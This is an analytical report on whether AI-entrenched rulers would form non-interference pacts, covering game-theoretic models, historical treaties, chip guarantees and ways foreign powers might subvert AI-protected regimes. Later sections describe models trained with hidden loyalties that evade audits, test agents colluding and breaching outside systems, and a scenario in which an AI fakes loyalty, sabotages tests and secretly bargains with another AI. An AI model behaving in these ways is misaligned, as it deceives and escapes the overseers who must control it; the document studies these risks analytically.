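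Nuclear weapons do much less against subversion, which is hard to trace. Rulers would therefore need no guarantee only if foreign plots were also nearly useless. That is plausible for plots that depend on bribing officers, since a ruler with automated force would rely on few officers, but less plausible for attacks on the software that controls his machines.

### Peace without an agreement

If all of this holds, revolts, invasions and foreign plots would almost never work, and great powers would have little reason to interfere in one another's domestic politics. In the previous section's game, each ruler gets 4 when both hold back, and a ruler who cheats while the other holds back gets 5. If good defences cut that 5 to 3.9, a ruler whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, even if they will never meet again. The rulers would then not need a deal, and neither would have to watch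 for cheating or threaten revenge.

Even without an agreement, secure rulers would look much like a cartel from outside, because none would meddle in another's politics and none would fall to a foreign plot. Competition authorities have a similar problem with petrol stations on the same street, which often charge the same price without colluding. The authorities look for conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and the same approach would work for rulers.

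If a great power spent money or risked soldiers to keep a rival's ruler in office, that would be one sign of a cartel, because indifference could not explain it. This would be weaker evidence if the ruler were a client, because a patron may rescue a client to keep a military base or a supplier.

Concessions would be good evidence of a deal if they came in pairs. For example, one government might shut down a radio station that broadcasts to the other's minorities just as the other expels a group of exiles. A ruler indifferent to the other's survival might do either for his own reasons, but the matching dates would be hard to explain otherwise.

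Punishment is harder to interpret as evidence of a cartel. A ruler who uncovered a foreign plot might retaliate out of anger even if he had never joined a pact. Retaliation would look more like enforcement of a pact if it roughly matched the offence and ended when the offender stopped. But a cartel that worked well might never have to punish anyone, so a lack of punishment would not rule one out.

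The clearest test of whether a pact was restraining rulers would come if one of them suddenly became vulnerable, perhaps because he was dying without an accepted heir or because someone had found a flaw in his control systems. Rulers who had held back only because plots were useless would now have a reason to try one, while those honouring a pact would still hold back and might even warn him about the flaw. This difference matters well before any crisis, because rulers who had never needed an agreement would have no inspectors, hotlines or habits of trust to rely on when they did need one.

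Public promises would not help much in telling the two apart. Firms hide price-fixing because it is illegal, but non-interference is a respectable diplomatic principle that any government can endorse without giving anything up.

### Rulers who feel threatened anyway

All of this assumes that rulers know how safe they are. Mueller replies to Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A ruler who wrongly thought that a rival could unseat him might still want a pact. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin already worry about their nuclear deterrents. Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they jointly called Donald Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield a threat to global strategic stability. Fearon, however, thinks that a near-perfect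 shield is out of reach.

Russian officials have feared subversion for much longer. They use "colour revolution" for the mass protests that toppled governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, and for later protests they blame on the West. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), by the end of Putin's first term in 2004 a consensus had formed that outsiders must have no part in building the Russian state, and these revolutions deepened Moscow's fears.

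Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, restated the fear in a June 2026 Izvestia article, *Принцип разрушения неугодных* ("The Principle of Destroying the Undesirable"). According to Vladimir Kolinichenko's report for the state broadcaster Vesti, he claimed that the West now uses AI to analyse conditions in target countries, find weak points among their elites and plan interventions. Shoigu was describing an adversary, and the reports gave no evidence for his claims. But his claims show a senior official worrying about the ruler's inner circle as well as about crowds, and Svolik's figures suggest that he is right to.

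Shoigu was less consistent about who is in danger. He wrote, in a passage quoted by NEWS.ru (2026), that no state is protected from the threat, whatever its political system, and he recommended that governments share their experience of countering it. Yet the Serbian outlet Kurir (2026) quoted him as saying that a colour revolution can succeed only in countries that are democratic by Western standards. His example of a failure was Belarus in 2020, where Alexander Lukashenko stopped the protests with what Shoigu called decisive measures. If only open societies fall, a ruler with total surveillance has little to fear and hardly needs other governments' experience. Shoigu may have meant that any state can be a target but only open ones fall. He also had reasons to exaggerate the threat, since blaming foreigners discredits protesters at home and gives Russia something to offer friendly governments.

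China's leader, Xi Jinping, used the same language at a 2022 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where he urged the other members, including Russia, to guard against outside attempts to start colour revolutions. In May 2026, Putin and Xi signed a declaration that opposes using human rights as a pretext for interfering in other states, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

None of these rulers is entrenched, so their fears may be reasonable, and greater security might calm them. Kim is perhaps the closest test case, since he is the third generation of his family to rule and has an estimated 40 to 50 warheads. Three weeks into the Iran war, he boasted that a "nuclear shield" protected his country, Stallard (2026) reported in *The Iran war will provoke a new nuclear age*. But GZERO Media's *North Korea's nuclear bet paid off* (2026) reports that his state media kept Khamenei's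 death from the public, which suggests he may not feel safe.

Entrenchment might even prolong such fears. The rulers most likely to entrench themselves are those who take every precaution, and they may not relax once they succeed. Software that ranks citizens and officials by how suspicious they look will always put someone at the top, even when nobody is plotting.

Fear does not necessarily lead to collusion, though, because a ruler who suspects everyone will also suspect the other members of a cartel. Kim seems to be relying on himself. Lim Eul-chul, a North Korea specialist quoted in The Korea Herald's *Is North Korean leader rattled by downfalls of Maduro and Khamenei?* (2026), called the intelligence work behind Khamenei's killing an existential threat to Kim and expected him to respond by turning the country into a fortress. Xi and Putin have chosen a mild form of cooperation. In a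 joint statement published by Xinhua (2026) in May, they supported each other's right to choose a social system and promised mutual non-interference, but called their relationship one of "non-alliance". They had also just extended their 2001 friendship treaty by five years (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, *No change in course*, 2026). In this report's terms, fear of subversion has so far produced a written non-interference pact between two great powers, but neither has publicly promised to keep the other's ruler in office.

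## The case that uneven AI progress would break any pact

The arguments so far depend on the balance of power between the rulers staying the same, but AI may upset it. If one ruler's systems improve much faster than the other's, he may soon be able to take over his rival's police networks or locate his nuclear submarines. The ruler who is falling behind must then decide whether to trust a promise that the other will soon be able to break with little risk. He may prefer to strike first, even though both would be better off keeping the peace.

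Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been shot can't retaliate, just as an unseated ruler couldn't in the repeated game.

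Fearon doubts that this pure form explains many wars. He thinks preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, are more common, and he cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Such a war can start even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives.

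Fearon's example, the First World War, partly concerns the survival of a regime. German leaders accepted the risk of war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. They and the Austrians feared that a stronger Russia would back the Slavs in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have gained by promising to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

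### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, as they were in the repeated game. Rulers A and B share a prize worth 1 a round, such as influence over the countries between them. Each ruler gives every round 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the whole prize over all rounds is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Either ruler can force a showdown through a coup, sabotage or war. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and each side suffers damage worth 1.

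Today each has an even chance of winning. If A strikes now, he can expect half of 10, minus the 1 he loses in a showdown, which is 4. But B's AI is improving quickly, and from the next round B will have a 0.9 chance of winning. A showdown would then be worth 9 − 1 = 8 to B, so he will not settle for less than 8. That leaves A at most 2, which is worth 1.8 today. B can also let A have all of this round's prize, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8 to A, so he strikes now.

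If B's chance will rise only to 0.6, a showdown next round is worth 5 to B. A can then keep up to 5, which is worth 4.5 today. Adding this round's prize makes waiting worth as much as 5.5 to A, more than the 4 it would get from a showdown now, so the pact can hold. If B's chance will rise above about 0.77, waiting is worth less than 4 to A and the pact breaks.

The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), gives the general rule that a deal breaks down when one side's power grows more between rounds than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the two rulers together save 2 by avoiding a showdown. If B's chance of winning jumps to 0.9, what he can secure by force rises from 4 to 8, or 7.2 in today's terms. That gain of 3.2 exceeds the saving, so the deal breaks down. If his chance rises only to 0.6, the gain is 0.5 and the deal can hold.

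B may sincerely want peace. Sharing the prize equally forever would give each ruler 5, while a showdown would give each 4. But B cannot convince A that he will keep sharing equally once he can demand more.

| What changes in the example | Chance of winning for B next round above which A strikes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 |
| Once stronger, B leaves A only what A could get by fighting | 0.57 |
| A showdown costs each side 0.2 | 0.60 |
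| A showdown costs each side more than about 2.1 | A never strikes |
| Both rulers give the next round a weight of 0.98, and a showdown still costs each a tenth of the value of all rounds | 0.71 |

Fearon assumes that the rising side dictates terms, as in the second row. On that assumption even a rise to 0.6 breaks the pact.

A nuclear war would cost far more than 2.1, so a ruler who could settle matters only by war would leave his rival alone however fast the rival was rising. Fearon's later argument that nuclear weapons will survive AI is therefore one of the best replies to his own theory of preventive war. A plot costs much less than a war, so a ruler who believed a plot would settle matters permanently might act after a fairly small shift in power. But low-cost plots seldom settle matters permanently, because someone loyal to the old ruler may take over.

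In the repeated game, patient rulers kept their promises because they valued the years of peace ahead. When power is shifting, though, a patient ruler cares more about the long period in which he will be weak, so a smaller shift is enough to make him strike. With the same proportional costs, a ruler who gave the next round a weight of only 0.6 would never strike. Entrenchment should make rulers more patient, so it would help a pact survive the temptation to cheat but make it more vulnerable to a sudden change in power.

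A pact can survive gradual shifts in power much more easily than sudden ones. If B's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.9 by a tenth each round, then at every step both sides would prefer some division of the prize to a showdown, provided B shared some of the benefits of peace. Russia and China have kept their 2001 friendship treaty while China's economy has grown from roughly four times the size of Russia's to more than eight times. However, Russia's large nuclear arsenal would make a showdown unattractive even if the shift were fast.

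Powell describes another reason to fight that doesn't depend on shifts in power. A state may choose to remove a rival if guarding against him forever would take more resources than removing him once. An entrenched ruler who expected to spend forty years defending his networks and officials against subversion would have to weigh that large expense against a single attempt to end the threat.

### Whether AI would bring a large enough jump

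Many people who write about AI expect a very large jump. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI to take over AI research, after which any lead would widen by itself and even a small one could become impossible to close. The leader would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to neutralise every rival's defences using few resources. Some proponents want the United States to offer China non-interference at that point, when nobody could make Washington keep its promise.

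*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, makes the same objection to any treaty signed in advance. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore the treaty because nobody could punish it. The post gives a more than 50% chance that a country would gain such an advantage if it alone had superintelligence. Another post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, guesses that the leading AI project is twice as likely to try for sole dominance as for a shared outcome. Both estimates are personal judgements with little evidence behind them.

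A ruler could strike because he feared a jump that was never going to come, since in the example A acts on what he believes B's chance will be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can't count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

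Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that good behaviour today is weak evidence of what a government would do once nobody could resist it, and that a sum that looks like a serious pledge now might be trivial after enormous AI-driven growth. The people in charge, or their aims, may also change. An entrenched ruler would stay in office longer than an American president, so changes of leader would matter less until he died.

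But entrenchment would also remove one way to make a promise believable. Leaders can stake their standing at home on keeping their word, so that they lose support if they break it. Fearon notes that a perfectly secure leadership has no domestic audience to answer to, and may be able to make its announcements credible only through its international reputation, expensive mobilisation or limited military action. This loss may be small in practice. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

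Uncertainty about the future can also help a pact survive. Patell and Guest argue that adversaries may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. In that case, they argue, modest reassurance might be enough. The example supports them. Suppose A thinks that B's chance will either jump to 0.9 next round or stay at 0.5 for good. If it stays at 0.5, waiting can be worth 6.4 to him. He should then strike only if he thinks the probability of a jump is above about two in three.

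### What happened to the pacts of 1933, 1939 and 1975

Rulers have promised to leave each other alone before, and some of those promises failed for reasons unrelated to shifts in power.

On 16 November 1933 Franklin Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, exchanged letters that opened diplomatic relations between their countries. Litvinov promised that the Soviet Union would not interfere in American affairs or host any group that aimed to overthrow the American political order. Roosevelt made the same promise, within the limits of his constitutional powers. Moscow was already home to the Communist International, or Comintern, which directed communist parties abroad, including the American one. The Comintern stayed there, and American communists took part in its Moscow congress in the summer of 1935. When the United States protested, the Soviet government replied that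 it was not responsible for the Comintern. Soviet intelligence also kept recruiting agents in the United States.

No change in the balance of power explains this, because the Soviet side never really kept the promise. It could cheat through the Comintern, which it claimed not to control, and Roosevelt did not think the offence was worth breaking off relations over. Stalin dissolved the Comintern in 1943, when he needed American help against Germany, but the spying continued. As Stigler feared would happen in a cartel, a member could cheat without being punished.

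The Nazi–Soviet pact of 23 August 1939 involved two dictators with much firmer control at home. Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other for ten years and not to join any alliance aimed at the other, and they secretly divided eastern Europe between them. In September they went further, secretly agreeing to suppress Polish agitation aimed at each other's territory and to tell each other how they were doing so. This is close to a cartel of rulers, though it covered only the territory of a third country.

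Stalin kept his side of the pact well. The Comintern stopped its campaign against fascism, and Soviet police handed several hundred German and Austrian prisoners to the Nazis, including communists who had fled from Hitler. The Soviet Union kept sending grain and oil to Germany until Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the pact.

Power had shifted in the meantime. France's defeat in 1940 had freed most of the German army, and Stalin was rebuilding an army that his purges had damaged. In January 1941 Hitler told his commanders that it would be better to attack while Soviet forces were still badly led and poorly equipped, which is almost exactly ruler A's reasoning. But Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, so he would probably have attacked eventually whatever the trend. Powell similarly argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because its leaders had become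 surer of what Hitler wanted and were unwilling to give it to him.

The Algiers accord of March 1975 fits the theory best. Iran had been arming Kurdish rebels in Iraq, with American and Israeli help. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, gave up Iraq's claim to the whole of the Shatt al-Arab, the river along the southern end of their border, and accepted a border down its main channel. In return the Shah of Iran stopped aiding the Kurds, and both sides promised to stop subversive infiltration across the border. The rebellion collapsed within weeks.

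Both rulers kept the bargain for more than three years. In October 1978, with protests spreading in Iran, Iraq forced out Ayatollah Khomeini, who had been preaching against the Shah from the Iraqi city of Najaf since 1965. Khomeini moved to a village near Paris, where the world's press could reach him more easily, and by the following February he was running Iran. Iraq had honoured the non-interference pact and even acted against the Shah's most dangerous opponent, but Iranians still overthrew the Shah.

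The revolution broke the pact. Purges and the loss of American supplies weakened Iran's army, while its new leaders called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam. He renounced the accord on 17 September 1980 and invaded five days later. Iraq had given up its claim to the river when it was weak, and Saddam now had the strength to try to take it back. He may also have expected his advantage to be brief, since Iran had about three times as many people. But the change of ruler in Tehran mattered at least as much as the change in military strength. If both countries had had entrenched rulers, there might have been no revolution and so no sudden weakness for Saddam to exploit.

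None of the rulers in these cases was entrenched, and Iran and Iraq were not great powers. Three pacts are also far too few to show how often a shift in power ends such agreements.

### The gap between the United States and China

The two countries most likely to produce a sudden shift through AI are the United States and China, although neither has an entrenched ruler today. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that the American AI company published in May, estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but describes this estimate as uncertain. The gap in coding appears smaller. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that a model called GLM-5 from the Chinese firm Zhipu scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Zhipu released GLM-5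 in February 2026, only two to three months after OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models. Coding scores may overstate how close a model is to its rivals in other respects.

Chips largely determine how quickly the gap could change. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes that tighter American controls on chips and on the copying of American models could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without them, it expects Chinese companies to be close behind or even ahead. On this view, the gap could grow several times larger or disappear within two years. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Both Anthropic and Remler wrote before the summer's AI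 releases.

Nobody knows how many months of lead would raise one ruler's chance of unseating another from 0.5 to 0.77. If people still do most AI research and both sides have secure nuclear weapons, a year's lead may change very little. If AI does the research, proponents of the dominance doctrine think a few months might be enough. Copying keeps the gap small, so Chinese spying on American companies, which Washington treats purely as a threat, may make a preventive strike less likely. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which suggests its leaders do not see themselves in ruler A's position.

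### Proposals for keeping the balance steady

Fearon pointed out that a rising state could avoid attack by giving away some of its new strength, and that states in classical European diplomacy sometimes let rivals gain territory when they gained some themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe what this could look like for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They propose putting a tamper-resistant security processor on each advanced AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for while revealing little else, or refuse any computation that broke an agreed rule.

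These processors could support two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, which in the example keeps B's chance near 0.5. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but bars it from threatening the others, for instance by building defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees and lagging states to prefer balance-of-power guarantees. The lagging states have the better argument, because unforeseen technologies could leave them hopelessly behind even if the leader kept its word.

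The simplest balance-of-power guarantee is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. It would slow the leader, but researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, and a state with more chips could find them faster. Capping what models can do would address this, but it would require tests that no government could cheat.

The leader could instead share its models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that other states could run them privately on protected chips, without being able to copy them or remove their safeguards, and that the leader could not take them back. But a model that finds weaknesses in software helps a ruler attack his rival's police network as well as defend his own. Sharing the wealth from AI would avoid that risk. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that rivals would find this very attractive compared with nuclear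 war if they could believe the offer. However, money would be poor compensation for a ruler who expected to lose his position.

A mutual veto would give a lagging ruler more protection. Each bloc could control licences that the other's chips needed to run, so the laggard could switch off much of the leader's AI if the leader broke its word. An entrenched ruler would find this especially hard to accept, because his surveillance and automated forces would run on such chips, and a rival could use the off switch to subvert his rule. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one bloc might hide a flaw in a licensing system to restrict the other's chips, and that whoever controls the AI in a largely automated military controls the country. The rulers could exempt police and military chips, but each would most fear those chips in a rival's hands.

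All these schemes depend on hardware that rivals trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could carry two processors, one built by each of two blocs, and lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of chips. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. But a thief might need to break into only one chip to extract a powerful model. States would also have to account for old chips without the processors. The greatest danger would be that one state found a way around the controls on its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility alone might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. Jointly built AI would raise similar fears of tampering.

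They think agreements that only monitor compliance would probably be more stable, because a government that saw a rival cheating could stop complying immediately, which would limit the cheater's lead. Monitoring would help less against a rival that rose openly. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides already know everything that matters, so better information could simply confirm to ruler A that he had to act soon. It would help him only if he could also slow B down, or if B's progress was less alarming than he had feared.

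Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to argue that such agreements could last. They assume that each side values winning the AI race about 1.5 times as much as the present balance and that the first to defect would have up to a 75% chance of winning. Even a 10% chance that the race would end in catastrophe might then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. The margin is thin, because if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for staying. A ruler who valued winning twice as much as the present balance would prefer to stay only if the chance of catastrophe were above one in three. Aarne and Petrie's catastrophes include a destructive war and the loss of control over AI. Either could end an entrenched ruler's hold on power, so he might take those risks more seriously than a politician who would soon leave office.

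## Whether a foreign power could still unseat a ruler protected by AI

A rival's lead in AI should frighten an entrenched ruler only if the rival could use it to remove him. A pact is most useful to him when subversion is possible but difficult, because he would not need one if nobody abroad could unseat him and would be foolish to rely on one if almost any rival could. A foreign power could break into the surveillance system, corrupt the AI that runs it, recruit the people who look after it, turn the public against the ruler or kill him. No great power has a ruler entrenched by AI, so the evidence on whether these methods would work comes from weaker governments, laboratory experiments and one fictional scenario.

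### Hacked cameras in Tehran

The killing of Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026 is the best-known case of a foreign power using a ruler's own surveillance against him. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Israel had had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. The encrypted footage went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel, according to The News (2026), which carried the story. One camera showed where the guards of senior officials parked, according to Olha Bereziuk's summary of the story in Babel. Israel compiled files on the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and on the officials they usually protected. Lawfare reported that on the day of the strike, the cameras and hacked phone networks helped confirm that Khamenei was meeting his senior officials as planned. The CIA also had human intelligence on him (Berman, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic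 cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*). Accounts differ on whether the strike itself was American, Israeli or joint.

Most of this comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, who had reason to advertise their skill. However, two other anonymous sources told the Associated Press that the attackers had used hacked cameras in their planning, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. Russia's security services also seem to believe this. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a reprint of a later Financial Times report, says FSB director Alexander Bortnikov told regional security chiefs in May that "backdoors" in Tehran's video system had helped the attackers find their victims. He may have been relying on the same press reports.

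Spies could hack cameras long before AI, but somebody then had to watch the footage. Newer software lets an analyst search it by describing what to look for, such as one man handing another a bag or a recently repainted car. A co-founder of Airis, a Washington company that sells such tools, told the Financial Times that AI had cut this work from days to minutes within a year. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but Iran's experience is consistent with it. Iran hacked security cameras in Israel but got limited use from them because it couldn't process the continuous footage.

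A single camera can still help to aim a missile. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites the head of Israel's cyber directorate as saying that Iranian forces took over a street camera outside the Weizmann Institute just before they hit the building in June 2025.

A ruler who depends on surveillance can make his own enforcers easier for a foreign power to find. According to the Financial Times report, Iran installed new cameras to monitor the crowds during the protests of December 2025. Israel hacked the cameras in real time and learned who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that the regime uses for security. When the Basij set up wartime checkpoints in March, Israel could identify its members even though many had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets.

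After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of the separate camera system that protects Putin and his closest aides, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. One of them said the system came back on only after engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet. A Ukrainian hacker claimed that people still regularly hack other cameras in Moscow, even around the Kremlin.

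Access to cameras doesn't unseat a ruler by itself, and in Khamenei's case it also took a bomb. For subversion, such access would probably be most useful to someone planning a coup, since AI would protect a ruler from his inner circle mainly by catching generals who plot. A foreign intelligence service inside the system could hide the plotters' meetings, or invent meetings between loyal generals so that the ruler purged them. In Tehran, Israel reportedly watched through the cameras and disrupted parts of some mobile phone towers near the site. Secretly altering what a ruler sees would be much harder than either.

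### Models with hidden loyalties

A foreign power could also tamper with the AI that analyses the footage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a secret loyalty, meaning that each covertly served one person's interests while otherwise behaving like an ordinary assistant. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, but only if the action would help a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met these conditions, and almost never when the user lacked such views or the action would have helped someone else.

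Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models. Their scripted tests never found it when the testers didn't know which politician the model served, even if they knew what would trigger the behaviour. An automated auditing tool also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones. When the testers knew the politician's name, the best scripted test on any model exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts, and most exposed it far less often or not at all.

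A 10% success rate can still be enough to expose the loyalty, because a tester can try again. If attempts were independent, thirty of them would have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once. A ruler also has a short list of suspects, since few states could corrupt his systems. But a careful enemy would make the model loyal to someone less obvious than a foreign president, such as a general who did not yet know that the enemy planned to make him ruler. Lamerton and Roger also trained models on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, and their tests exposed those loyalties in at most 3% of attempts, even with the politician's name.

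Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. This favours a ruler who trains his own models over one who uses a foreign model and can't see its training data. But his own data may also be poisoned, because much of it would probably come from the open internet. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also cite evidence that such behaviours can survive safety training.

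Engineers can also examine a model's internal workings. In research that Lamerton and Roger cite, fairly simple probes detected one kind of planted behaviour this way, though nobody knows whether they would work on a model trained to deceive. Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is also very different from a police system. A corrupted surveillance model would only need to overlook a few names, which might be harder to spot than incitement, but nobody has publicly shown that a foreign power could plant such a flaw in a working system.

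### AI agents as intruders

A foreign power could also use AI to break into the ruler's systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests.

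These incidents are weak evidence that agents could break into a secret police network, which is probably a much harder target than a company that shares software with the public. They are better evidence that isolation can fail without a traitor or a brilliant enemy, because in both cases the developers had meant to confine the agents. They also suggest that rulers could find it hard to police a non-interference pact. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. A ruler whose agents strayed into a rival's network might sincerely deny it, and the rival would have little reason to believe him.

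### The betrayal in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a ruler's own AI changing sides in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress with two endings, much of which they describe as guesswork. In the more hopeful ending, an American company slows down long enough to build AI that does what its owners want. China's leaders, afraid of falling further behind, settle for a quick method of keeping their AI obedient. The method fails, and their most advanced system, DeepCent-2, only pretends to be loyal.

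In June 2028 American diplomats warn the Chinese government that DeepCent-2 is probably disloyal, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run a set of American-designed tests on their own computers, but have older Chinese models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is loyal. The diplomats suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, but fail to persuade China's leaders.

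In July DeepCent-2, which doesn't care about China, secretly offers the American system, Safer-4, a deal to betray the Party in return for a share of the resources in space. The two systems hide their bargain inside a peace treaty that both governments welcome. They design a new AI to enforce the treaty, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its owners only about the treaty. Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Party's AI sabotages the Party's attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow.

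This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely such a betrayal is. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose to make the American system honest and the Chinese one disloyal, and both have to be far more capable than people for the plot to work. If neither government could control its AI, the American president would have as much to fear as the Party. The story also depends on China's leaders giving a single system a role in diplomacy, the military and security, which a suspicious ruler might avoid by using several systems that check one another.

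Still, it shows why rulers would struggle to protect one another from this danger. The Americans' warning is true, but Chinese leaders can't check it without letting a rival examine the system that keeps them in power. Members of a cartel would face the same difficulty if they offered to test one another's AI for hidden loyalties. The shared enforcer resembles the one that Finnveden and colleagues suggested for holding rivals to a compromise. Here, though, the AIs design it, and one side's leaders don't know its real purpose.

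### The people who run the system

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes that a state stop an enemy's AI from seizing its nuclear command system by "air-gapping" the system, or physically separating it from outside networks. But he imagines an AI getting around the gap by brainwashing or extorting the system's operators, and he isn't sure what anyone could do about that. In *AI 2027*, American agents try to disrupt a heavily guarded Chinese research site, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the best ways in are through its chip supply, its power and the few people who work there.

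A ruler who relied on automated force would have far fewer people to worry about than one who relied on an army and a secret police. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 engineers can each alter the ruler's control system, and that each has a 1% chance per year of coming under foreign control, independently of the others. The chance that at least one comes under foreign control is 18% in a year and 87% in a decade. With 500 such people, it would be 99% in one year.

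The ruler could require two engineers to approve every change. If he never catches engineers who have switched sides, the chance that a foreign power has at least two by the end of the decade is 58%. If he catches or replaces them within the year, the chance that it has at least two in the same year at some point in the decade is about 16%. A two-person rule would work much better if the ruler could also find traitors quickly, which AI surveillance should be good at. But the engineers he most needs to watch maintain the surveillance software. A separate system with its own staff would help, as long as the two staffs did not collude.

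A single traitor may be enough to reveal where the ruler is, but secretly reprogramming his forces would be harder. Extortion can also leave traces, and if an engineer reports it, the ruler can feed the foreign service false information.

### Persuading the public

A foreign power might also try to persuade millions of people to support it. Fearon considers this fanciful. He writes that an AI that could quickly get huge majorities to agree on whatever its master wanted would have a god-like power, and he expects AI to produce more scepticism and division instead.

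AI has since become very good at persuading individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging typed messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. In the first two experiments, AI shifted their views by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did. It beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In another experiment, it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

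The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Debaters sent about 54 words at a time, in about a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell them apart, so a foreign power would lose little by lying.

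AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

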